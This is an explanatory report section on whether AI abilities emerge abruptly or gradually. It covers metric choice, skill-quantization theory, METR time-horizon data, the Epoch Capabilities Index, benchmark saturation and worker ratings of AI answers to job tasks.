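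A jump in exact-match accuracy can therefore be real for the clerk, but in the table the rise is slow. The success rate climbs from 10% to 90% over a roughly 480-fold increase in model size, whether the task requires one correct digit or five. Extra steps mainly delay this rise. Requiring five correct digits instead of one multiplies the loss by five, and a model needs 25 times as many parameters to offset that. Because of the delay, the sizes that researchers test include the flat beginning of the curve. The clerk may still stop adding up invoices within a single week, once the success rate passes the usefulness threshold.

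The metric also affects whether a developer can predict the change. As the model grows from 0.1 to 1 billion parameters, the clerk's success rate stays below 1%, but the average number of digit errors falls from 4.8 to 3.2. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore recommend smooth metrics for forecasting. A developer who tracks one might predict when a model will cross the clerk's threshold, even while the clerk's success rate is still near zero.

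GPT-3's addition results partly fit this picture. If the loss on the whole answer falls as the number of parameters to the power −0.93, accuracy follows a smooth curve, with about 0.6% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. The fit is weak evidence because the curve has two adjustable numbers and only three results to match, but it shows that accuracy could have risen this way without an abrupt change.

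Changing the metric removes the sudden corner in the curve, but GPT-3's skill at addition still improved far faster than average loss on ordinary text. On the same approximation, its loss on addition fell to about an eleventh between those two sizes. Michaud and colleagues found that in Pythia, a family of open models, average loss on ordinary text fell in proportion to model size raised to the power −0.083. At that rate, a 13-fold increase in size lowers the average loss by about a fifth.

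### Jumps under smooth measures

Wei and colleagues had already considered the marking explanation in 2022 and found it incomplete. They agreed that exact match can hide gradual gains on long answers, and showed that on six BIG-bench tasks the loss improved even at model sizes where the usual score stayed near chance. But jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the model picks one option, with no intermediate steps to get wrong.

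Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice grading is itself all-or-nothing. With two options, a model that raises its probability for the correct one from 49% to 51% goes from no credit to full credit. The Brier score, which here is the squared difference between 1 and that probability, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24.

However, replacing the mark with a smooth measure doesn't always remove the jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports results on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, for models saved during training. Accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score all improved markedly only after the loss on the training text had dropped below a certain value. Because average loss falls so slowly with size, plotting results against loss compresses the horizontal axis. At Pythia's rate, a 10% lower loss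 takes about 3.6 times as many parameters, so a steep rise on this plot could look much gentler against size. But a stretch with no improvement on the loss plot would also be flat when plotted against size.

The 2025 survey of the dispute also lists modular arithmetic, a periodic table test and two translation tasks as cases where the choice of metric doesn't explain the jumps. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), several continuous measures, including word length and the vocabulary in the model's output, jumped at the same point.

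Jumps can also come from chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models on addition from many different random starting points. It scored each answer by the worst loss on any of its tokens, which changes continuously as the model does, so that the scoring method would not create jumps. The runs still fell into clusters. If runs of the same size either learn the skill or fail to, a larger model may mainly have a better chance of learning it. The average over many runs would then rise smoothly with size, but a developer who trains one model at each size would see a jump at whichever size the skill first appeared.

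Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, tested the marking explanation most directly by looking for jumps in the loss itself. They trained language models on ten problems with known algorithms, such as adding binary numbers or finding the shortest path through a network. For each amount of computing power, they tried many combinations of model size and training settings and kept the best result. On six of the ten problems, the loss improved slowly or not at all over a wide range of computing power, then dropped quickly. On addition and three others, it stayed roughly constant and then fell almost to zero.

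The jump depended on the length of the problem as well as its type. One of the six tasks was to find the stretch of a number sequence with the largest sum. The loss showed no separate phases with sequences of 8 numbers, but it did with longer ones. On addition, the drop in loss came at higher computing power when the numbers were longer, but its shape stayed the same.

Naidu and colleagues then studied the models during the flat phase with linear probes, which are simple formulas trained to estimate a particular quantity from a model's internal state. In addition problems, for example, probes could recover the carry, the 1 that passes from one column to the next, in the early columns before the loss dropped. The researchers call such quantities quiet features because the model computes them without any visible benefit to its answers.

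Erasing the carry from models that had learned to add raised the loss on 16-bit addition from under one billionth to 0.03, while a random erasure left it almost unchanged. Erasing one of the input digits had no effect on 16-bit addition but raised the loss to 0.79 on 32-bit addition. Many quiet features also faded after the loss dropped. A finished model clearly uses the carry, but it may not use the version that formed during the flat phase, so the experiment doesn't establish that early progress caused the later jump. It does show that a model can learn while its loss stays flat.

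*Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that some abilities might truly appear abruptly while others are effects of the metric. The algorithm experiments now provide clear examples of abilities that appear abruptly in small models.

### The quantization model

In their quantization model, Michaud and colleagues derive the power law in the average loss by assuming that a network learns separate skills, called quanta, and either has a given skill or lacks it. The network learns the skills in order of how often the training text requires them, starting with the most common. The model assumes that the frequency of the kth skill is proportional to k^(−(α+1)), where α is a positive number unrelated to the slope α of a logistic curve.

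Suppose each prediction needs one skill. The loss is a if the model has that skill and b, which is higher, if it doesn't. After learning n skills, the model pays the extra loss b − a only on text that needs one of the others, so its average loss lies above a by an amount proportional to

Σ k^(−(α+1)) over all k greater than n ≈ n^(−α) / α

The loss above its floor therefore falls as n^(−α), where n is the number of skills the model has learned. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model's size, so the loss above its floor also follows a power law in size.

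The same formula shows why the arrival of a single skill is not visible in the average. The nth skill reduces the sum by n^(−(α+1)), and the sum remaining before it is about n^(−α)/α, so the skill lowers the loss above its floor by a fraction of about α/n. For the hundredth skill, that is 0.4% with α = 0.4 and 0.08% with Pythia's 0.083, and later skills have an even smaller effect. On the text that needs the skill, however, learning it removes the whole gap between b and a.

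Michaud and colleagues first tested this on an artificial dataset with 500 small tasks. In each task, the network received a string of 100 random bits and had to predict whether the number of ones in three particular positions was odd or even. It also had to learn which three positions mattered for each task. The researchers made some tasks much more common than others (α = 0.4) and trained networks with 10 to 500 hidden neurons on between 10,000 and 5 million examples. Networks failed each task below a certain amount of training data and solved it above that amount. More common tasks generally needed less data, while the average loss followed a power law. Varying network size gave the same pattern with more noise, possibly because a network's random starting point affected which tasks it learned.

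The results on ordinary text were less clear-cut. Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters on about 10 million tokens. The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. They suggest that predicting these tokens draws on many skills, each of which helps a little. They call such tokens polygenic, a term from genetics.

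The theory is hard to refute with loss curves alone, because it can explain a sharp drop as one skill and a smooth decline as many. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that an underlying smooth process might be the simpler explanation. They also did only one training run at each model size, so some sharp drops may be noise.

In an attempt at a more independent check, a program grouped 10,000 tokens by how the smallest model would have to change to predict each one better. Tokens that would change the model in similar ways presumably rely on the same skill. Some groups made obvious sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. The theory predicts that group sizes should fall with rank to the power −1.08, and the measured value was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This agrees with the theory, but also with any α from about 0.04 to 0.44.

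### What decides the order of skills

The quantization model orders skills by frequency alone and treats them as independent, though Michaud and colleagues suspected that some skills might depend on others. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, cite two successors to that model. Nam and colleagues (2024) derived scaling laws from skills whose frequencies follow a power law, using an exactly solvable version of the parity problem. Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed a Domino model, in which unequal tasks or dependencies between them cause skills to be learned one after another.

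Minniti and colleagues replace frequency with a ratio, the share of examples that need a skill divided by the difficulty of learning it given the skills the network already has. In their example, x⁸ is hard to learn directly but easy for a network that can square a number, since it only has to square three times. A network may therefore learn a skill late, even if every example needs it, when it lacks the simpler skills involved.

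In one test of this idea, researchers trained a network on 64 unrelated parity tasks, each involving two bits and appearing at a different frequency. The loss on each task dropped sharply at its own time, generally earlier for more common tasks (the rank correlation between frequency and learning time was −0.80). The average loss declined smoothly, over a transition 22.6 times as broad as the median task's.

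A second experiment shows how performance on a single task can improve in stages. Each of 32 tasks combined two yes-or-no computations, one shared by all the tasks and one of its own. The answer was "no" if both computations gave "yes", and "yes" otherwise. When a network has learned only the task's own computation, that computation gives "no" half the time, so the answer must be "yes" and the loss is zero. The other half of the time, the answer depends on the shared computation, and the network can do no better than chance, which gives a loss of one bit. The average loss is therefore half a bit. In the example that Minniti and colleagues display, the loss paused at almost exactly that level, then collapsed once the network had learned the shared computation.

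During the pause, a network that guesses between two answers in half the cases is right three quarters of the time, which may be far too rarely for a user who needs correct answers. It becomes reliable only when it learns the last missing part of the task, even though the loss had already been falling in stages.

The order in which a network learns skills also depends on the mix of training examples. Minniti and colleagues varied how often a compound task appeared in the data relative to the simpler task it builds on. When the ratio was 1.1, the network learned the simpler task first. At a ratio of 5, it learned most of the compound tasks before the simpler ones, presumably by a direct method that didn't reuse the simpler ones. Two developers training for the same skills could therefore see them appear in different orders.

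### Breakthroughs hidden in the training loss

The parity experiments show that sudden learning can produce smooth averages when researchers design the tasks that way. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for the same effect without defining the skills in advance. They trained a model with 9 million parameters to add two three-digit numbers and recorded its loss on each of 5,000 output tokens every 20 steps. They then used a program to group tokens whose loss changed in similar ways over time.

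Grouping by loss recovered the position of each digit, because the model learned different positions at visibly different times. It didn't isolate carrying, since even in the group with the highest share of carries, only 51% of the tokens involved one. This may be because predicting one digit takes several skills, so the loss on that digit averages over them.

Kangaslahti and colleagues therefore also split the loss by the direction in which training moves the model. The model moves through a space with one dimension per parameter, and a small movement in any direction changes the loss by a calculable amount. They selected directions in which the loss surface curved most sharply and computed how much of each token's improvement came from movement along each one. Similarly, splitting a household's savings by cause as well as by month may show that a steady total contains a sudden drop in the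 heating bill and a gradual rise in wages.

When the researchers grouped tokens by their improvement along single directions, 97% of the tokens in the purest group were carries. They also counted hidden breakthroughs, which they define as groups whose learning accelerated most after step 1,000, when the average loss had already levelled off. Of these groups, 35.5% qualified, compared with none when they grouped tokens by the loss on each token.

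Smooth averages don't always conceal jumps on individual tasks. In this experiment, splitting the average into single tokens revealed no late breakthroughs. They appeared only after the researchers also split each token's loss by direction, which users don't observe. A model can therefore change abruptly inside while improving gradually on a single item.

The 35.5% figure also reflects when the curves accelerate more than how sharply they do. Even a gently bending curve has a point where it accelerates most, and a group is counted if that point comes late enough on average. The plotted curves do show steep changes, but the percentage alone doesn't show how steep they are.

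The same method gave similar results on English. Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a model with 40 million parameters on Wikipedia and found groups of tokens that matched grammatical patterns, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. For some groups, the loss along one direction changed suddenly while the overall loss on the same tokens stayed smooth. Before grouping, the researchers discarded tokens whose loss rose along the direction being studied, about half of the 12,600 tokens for each direction. The groups therefore show what kinds of breakthrough exist, but not how much of the model's learning happened through breakthroughs.

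### From small models to frontier models

The parity and algorithm experiments show that a neural network can learn single tasks abruptly while its average performance improves smoothly. They can show this because the researchers know exactly which skills each task requires and can test each skill separately. This control also limits what can be inferred about frontier models, because the researchers determine much of the spread in thresholds when they choose the tasks and their frequencies. In a real benchmark, that spread has to be measured.

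GPT-3 is also much larger, with over 4,000 times as many parameters as the Wikipedia model that Kangaslahti and colleagues studied. Their method relies on frequent snapshots of the model during training and on a curvature calculation that takes a lot of compute. They say the snapshots may not be feasible for larger models.

Real tasks probably need more skills than toy tasks do, so how abruptly a network becomes able to do them depends on how close together it learns those skills. Suppose, in the quantization model with α = 0.4, that a network learns a skill once it has seen a fixed number of examples of it. If a task needs the 1,000th and 1,100th most common skills, the network needs about 14% more data to learn the second than the first. If the task needs the 100th and 10,000th, the second takes about 630 times as much data as the first. A user who can work with a partial result would see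 a quick change in the first case and a long, gradual one in the second. In either case, a user who needs both skills would see no benefit until the network learns the rarer one.

Toy experiments usually vary size, data or training time and hold the method fixed, but developers change the method too. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, Wei and colleagues found that PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion didn't. They suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons. In another case, researchers first found that training on written instructions helped only models with 68 billion parameters or more, but a different team soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion. The size at which an ability appears is therefore a poor guide to when users will get it.

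Users also see only the models that developers release. A skill that forms gradually over months of training can look sudden if it falls between two releases, and users may never see that a skill changed abruptly in the middle of a training run. Further training can also make a model useful without making it larger. Wei and colleagues cite OpenAI's InstructGPT, where training on human feedback let a 1.3-billion-parameter model outperform much larger models in human ratings across a broad set of uses.

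## Benchmark data: the single tasks behind time horizons and composite indices

Outsiders can't observe a frontier model during training, but they can give every released model the same tasks and record which ones it passes. METR does this with software tasks and publishes the results of individual attempts. Readers can use these data to compare the smooth aggregate trend in time horizons with results on the single tasks used to calculate it.

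### From passes and failures to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes METR's original suite of 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps that took a person up to 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 took a person between a minute and 30 hours and covered programming, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The other seven were eight-hour problems in machine-learning research.

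Skilled professionals made timed attempts at most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean time of the successful attempts, so if one person took one hour and another took four, the length is two hours. METR leaves out failed attempts, which probably makes some of the hardest tasks look shorter than they are.

Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked the attempts. Where a task produces a score instead of a clear pass or fail, METR sets a pass mark based on human performance. It then fits this curve to each model's results:

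log-odds of success = b × log₁₀(h / t)

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% time horizon and b is the success-duration slope, written as a positive number. If a task is as long as the horizon, the log-odds are 0 and the model has a 50% chance of success. If the task is ten times as long, the log-odds are −b, so with b = 2 the chance falls to 12%.

The horizons calculated this way grew from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, doubling about every 207 days. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR attributes these shifts mainly to the new tasks and random noise, so the measured speed of the trend depends partly on which tasks the suite contains.

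### Success rates on single tasks

The curve gives the same chance of success for all tasks of the same length. In METR's GPT-5 example, that average hid the difference between tasks the model always passed and tasks it always failed. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 83% of sets of repeated runs were unanimous, meaning every run passed or every run failed, across 228 tasks and 26 models. Many of these sets reveal little, since a strong model passes a ten-second task every time, but the share is still far above what task length alone would predict.

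A small experiment with METR's own code gives a closer view. Researchers took five real issues from an internal project, split one of them in two, and had three models attempt each one at least five times. The project's maintainers marked each solution from 0, for work that needed a fundamental rewrite, to 1, for work they could merge as it was. The average marks were:

| Issue | Maintainer's own time | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | o1 |
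|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 minutes | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| B | 5 minutes | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| C | 5 minutes | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 20 minutes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 20 minutes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 235 minutes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Twelve of the 18 averages are exactly 0. On issue B, GPT-4o failed every time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a few months newer, succeeded every time. Issue A looks more like a gradual improvement. Issue C required only simple comments in ten files, but no model completed it in about 30 attempts. Six issues are too few to show how fast success on a typical task changes, and the three models come from two developers. But the results show that models can start passing three tasks at very different times, even if each takes the same person five minutes.

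Across METR's whole suite, the average correlation between two models' results was about 0.73, so tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others.

### How long the rise from 10% to 90% takes

METR's formula also gives the speed at which tasks of a fixed length become passable. A success rate of 10% has log-odds of −2.20 and a rate of 90% has log-odds of 2.20, so the model has to gain 4.39. Each time the horizon h doubles, log₁₀ h rises by 0.301, which adds 0.301 × b to the log-odds at every task length. Therefore

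time from 10% to 90% = 4.39 / (0.301 × b) × doubling time

The published 50% and 80% horizons determine the slope b. A success rate of 80% has log-odds of 1.39, so b is 1.39 divided by log₁₀ of the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon.

On the older suite, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. For GPT-5, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes METR's figures of 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. These figures lead to:

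| Model | Slope b | Doublings of the horizon from 10% to 90% | Time at four months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.88 | 7.8 | 2.6 years |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.35 | 10.8 | 3.6 years |

An employer with many different tasks of about the same length would therefore see AI go from failing most of them to completing most of them over roughly three years. Mertens and colleagues found a much flatter slope in workers' ratings of AI on ordinary job tasks, which would make the rise even slower.

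The calculation is sensitive to the slope. On its fitted curve, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds at 90% of seven-minute tasks and 10% of 206-hour tasks, but the longest tasks in the suite take about 30 hours, where the curve is at 26%, so everything below that is extrapolation. If Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon were 54 minutes instead of 27, as METR's alternative curves allow, its rise would take 2.6 years, the same as GPT-5's. The difference between the two models may be mostly noise, because Nguyen and Fithian predicted held-out results better when they gave every model the same slope.

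OpenAI's internal figures provide a partly independent check. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the company's agents completed 23% of research tasks of two to four hours in March and 46% by the time of OpenAI's November report. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The log-odds of success rose by 1.05 on the shorter tasks and 1.28 on the longer ones. If the measurements were about seven months apart, a rise from 10% to 90% at that pace would take 29 months for the shorter tasks and 24 for the longer ones. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved, which could have raised or lowered these rates.

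In the same data, single tasks can be far from the average. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. The gap in log-odds is 2.42, or about 16 months at the pace of progress on the shorter tasks. Agents could therefore reach the same success rate on the work of two employees at the same company more than a year apart.

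In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's horizons greatly overstate the length of the tasks AI can complete in real research work. He also finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's data predict. If horizons double more slowly on real work than on METR's suite, the success rate on a given task takes proportionally longer to rise from 10% to 90%.

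### A single task compared with its average

The three-year estimate describes the average of all tasks of one length, which also reflects differences between their thresholds, so success on a single task can rise faster. As the theory of averages showed, if the thresholds have spread s and each task's own rise has width w, the average rises over a range proportional to √(s² + w²), while success on one task rises over a range proportional to w.

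GPT-5's tasks split evenly into those it always passed, always failed and sometimes passed, which gives a rough estimate of the ratio of s to w. METR normally launches six runs per task. If the six runs are independent, and thresholds and luck both follow bell curves, this split appears when s is about 2.9 times w, so w / √(s² + w²) is about a third.

At GPT-5's slope, the average takes 2.6 years to go from 10% to 90%, while a single task would take about ten months. For a client who needs 95% reliability, the rise from 50% would take roughly seven months on a single task and 20 months on the average. The single-task rise is abrupt compared with the trend in the average, but a user who tried every new model would still see it happen over several releases.

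The estimate probably overstates abruptness, because runs can agree for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. It also assumes that the task has the same threshold for all models, but a user who switches between developers might see models fail the task, then pass it, then fail it again.

### Tasks that become passable together

Nguyen and Fithian also tested how well human completion time, which METR uses to measure tasks, tracks their difficulty for models. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models pass it, then compared this with human time. Difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly changes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on the time-horizon chart.

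In their plot of success rates at fixed task lengths against release date, the curves for four-minute and 15-minute tasks almost coincide, so models became able to pass both kinds of task at nearly the same time. One reason may be that human time is a poor measure of difficulty for tasks this short. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

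With the flat stretch included, the statistical model predicted held-out results better than the baseline on all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian used. Most of the improvement came from AI models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. But Nguyen and Fithian gave every task the same steepness, so their fit can't show whether some tasks switch abruptly from failure to success while others improve slowly.

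In one case, scores on the long tasks in METR's original suite also rose together. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 58% of the mixed tasks, which ranged from a minute to 30 hours, and 4% of the eight-hour research problems. OpenAI's o3, released about two months later, passed 65% and 40%. The gain was moderate on the large, varied set but tenfold on the small, specialised one. There were only seven research problems, so a single shared skill could account for much of the jump. The pass mark may also exaggerate it, because METR gave credit only for matching the average score of people who had spent about eight hours on the problem. When METR used partial scores instead, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon rose from about one hour to nearly two.

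### When the long tasks run out

Estimating a time horizon requires tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it passes, and long tasks that models fail are running out. METR's January revision had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. In February 2026 it put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee 2026) reports Joel Becker of METR saying that adding or removing a single task could move the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

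A sharp rise in a time horizon at this end of the scale is therefore weak evidence of a sharp rise in ability. Longer tasks would help, but Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, assuming someone with the right skills would take the job.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities continue along an exponential trend. Models remained weaker at work that requires judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. In another test, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. These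 results suggest that models' time horizons may rise on tasks that a program can mark while the models produce little or no usable output on work that only an expert can judge.

### How Epoch AI fits one number per model

The Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't use human times, so it can include tests of any kind. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. A program adjusts every model's capability C and every benchmark's difficulty D and slope α until the S-curves come as close as possible to the published scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared through other models tested on both.

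Only differences between C and D matter, so adding 10 to every C and D would change nothing. The researchers therefore fix one benchmark, a common-sense test called WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They then rescale the results to produce the published index.

A single number discards the differences between models of similar overall ability. Anthropic's Claude models did better than their capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the index explained an average of 71% of the variation between models. The rest includes noise and the specialisation that matters to a programmer choosing a model.

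### Benchmarks that jump while the index climbs

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. iXBT reports that OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At 14 points a year, scores on a benchmark with slope α take 4.39 / (14α) years to rise from 10% to 90%. That is about 18 months for ARC-AGI (α = 0.21) and nearly four years for WeirdML (α = 0.08).

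Scores on some benchmarks have risen much faster. ARC-AGI-3 is a newer set of interactive puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. When it came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the September score came from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. With a harness that used OpenAI's tools for managing the model's working memory, the same model scored 99.9% on the same day.

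If we treat the scores as success rates, their log-odds rose by 5.8 between March and September. At ARC-AGI's slope, that rise would take 28 points on the index, or about two years of growth at Epoch AI's rate. Either ARC-AGI-3's environments have very similar thresholds, so a small general gain raised scores on most of them, or the newest models improved much faster at this kind of puzzle than at everything else. We can't tell from the average score which explanation is right.

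Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose almost as sharply, but they are harder to compare because the problem set changed. QbitAI (2026), a Chinese technology outlet, reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that the best model scored about 5% on the original 50 problems in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Between those dates, Epoch AI replaced the original set with a corrected set of 43, as part of an update that fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A model can't reliably pass a problem whose official answer is wrong, so part of the rise may come from the corrections.

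Such jumps don't show in the index, partly because each model's estimated capability has to fit its scores on many benchmarks, which limits the influence of one extraordinary result. Scores on new benchmarks also tend to start near zero, because designers often choose tasks that current models fail. This makes a new benchmark's difficulty hard to estimate until some model does well on it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that it probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

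The index may not grow as steadily as the yearly figures suggest. METR spent August to October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and found that progress on the company's benchmark index had been 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that the earlier rate may have been unusually low. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi notes that public models alone could be read as showing one step up at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, a reading that no longer works once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. The step still matters most to people who can use only released models.

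### From partial progress to a finished job

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has a simulated computer network in which an attack takes 32 steps. Earlier models completed only part of the attack, and later ones completed all of it. The same attempts can produce a smooth score when measured by steps completed and an abrupt one when measured by full attacks completed.

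Suppose the steps are independent and equally hard, and an attempt ends at the first failure. At 90% reliability per step, a model completes about 9 steps on average and finishes the whole task 3% of the time. At 95% it completes 15 steps and finishes 19% of the time, and at 98% it completes 23 and finishes 52% of the time. From 90% to 98% reliability, the average number of completed steps rises less than threefold, while the completion rate rises about fifteenfold. Real steps differ in difficulty, so a model could get stuck at one step until it learns a particular skill, and the number of completed steps would then also stay flat before jumping.

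### Benchmarks that stop measuring

A benchmark can also hide changes when it no longer separates the best models. Lee's example is MMLU, the exam from the training experiments. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and scores in 2024 and 2025 were 88.7% and 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers honestly can't get much above 93%. Any later improvement on a particular kind of question can therefore barely raise the score.

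Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models' scores are near the highest observed and too close together to tell the models apart reliably. Their saturation index is e^(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models divided by the expected error in that gap. The index approaches 1 as the gap shrinks. Of the 60 language benchmarks they studied, 29 were saturated, and older ones were more likely to be.

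That proportion depends on how Akhtar and colleagues estimate error. They treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n, so that very large benchmarks don't dominate the analysis. For a 400-question test on which the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88%, their method counts 20 questions and gives an index of 0.96, in the highest of their five categories. Counting all 400 would give 0.44, or moderate. When they varied this setting, the ranking of benchmarks stayed similar, but only about a fifth of the benchmarks stayed in the same category.

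The study also found that benchmarks with private test questions saturated about as fast as public ones, while benchmarks written by experts took longer to saturate. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the finding about private questions is tentative.

### Jaggedness profiles

One response to these problems is to publish several scores for each model. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, use "jaggedness" for the uneven pattern of strengths and weaknesses that AI models show compared with people. They propose a profile that lists a model's performance on each ability relative to a human population:

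z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the z values, which are capped at 3 in either direction so that a few superhuman abilities don't dominate. A model that is equally far above or below people at everything therefore has a J of 0.

Their worked example has two abilities. On AIME, a mathematics competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 against a human average of 6.24, a z of 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, a z of −1.02. Its average z is 0.49 and its J is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro's z values were 2.29 and 0.47, which raised the average to 1.38 and lowered J to 0.91. Most of the change came from the visual puzzles, where Gemini 2.5 Pro was below the human average and Gemini 3 Pro was above it. Someone who needed that skill would learn far more from the separate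 z values than from the average.

The profile has limits for such a user too. Two abilities are enough to illustrate the method but not to show whether models are becoming smoother in general. The cap also lowers J once a model exceeds it on several abilities, even if large differences between them remain. And each entry is an average over many tasks, measured against what people can do. The client who needs faultless translations of manuals has to know how often the model produces one, and a model could be three standard deviations above the average person at languages and still fall short of 93%.

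Morris and colleagues suggest three ways to choose the abilities. Psychologists' categories, such as memory and reasoning, give a short list, but it may not predict practical results. Practical skills such as coding are easier for users to interpret, but the available catalogues list from 232 work activities to about 14,000 skills. Developers could also use data on how people use AI, which would match real demand but lag behind changes in what models can do.

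Some evaluators report separate results for a handful of difficult tasks. METR (2026) used five in its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. One was a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly, and another was to assess a set of conceptual arguments. A reader can compare each result with one kind of work, though five tasks can't represent everything that AI researchers do.

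## Worker ratings: how AI success changes across thousands of job tasks

Most of METR's tasks come from software and research, and a program can often mark the results. Mertens and colleagues looked for the same pattern in ordinary jobs, from waiting tables to legal work. The July 2026 version of their study contains 60,845 ratings of answers from 41 language models released between June 2023 and August 2025. The raters had worked in the jobs themselves.

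### From a job description to a rating

The tasks come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and their tasks. The researchers had GPT-4 estimate how much time a language model could save on each of 18,786 tasks, and kept the 11,768 with estimates of at least 10%. This removed most physical work. GPT-5 then wrote several instances of each remaining task, each about 150 words long and containing all the necessary information. In one, a waiter must write three separate bills for a table of five after the till breaks down, with a happy-hour discount and different taxes on food and alcohol. The published results cover 6,648 of the tasks and 12,078 instances.

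Five of the 41 models answered each instance, in no more than 700 words. An online participant with at least six months' experience in the occupation first confirmed that the instance was realistic, then rated all five answers from 1 to 9 as a manager would see them. The participants did not know that AI had written the answers. A score of 1 to 3 means that the answer needs substantial or complete rework, and 4 to 6 means that it is useful after editing. A 7 means that it is just good enough to use as delivered, an 8 that it matches an average worker's answer, and a 9 that it is better than that.

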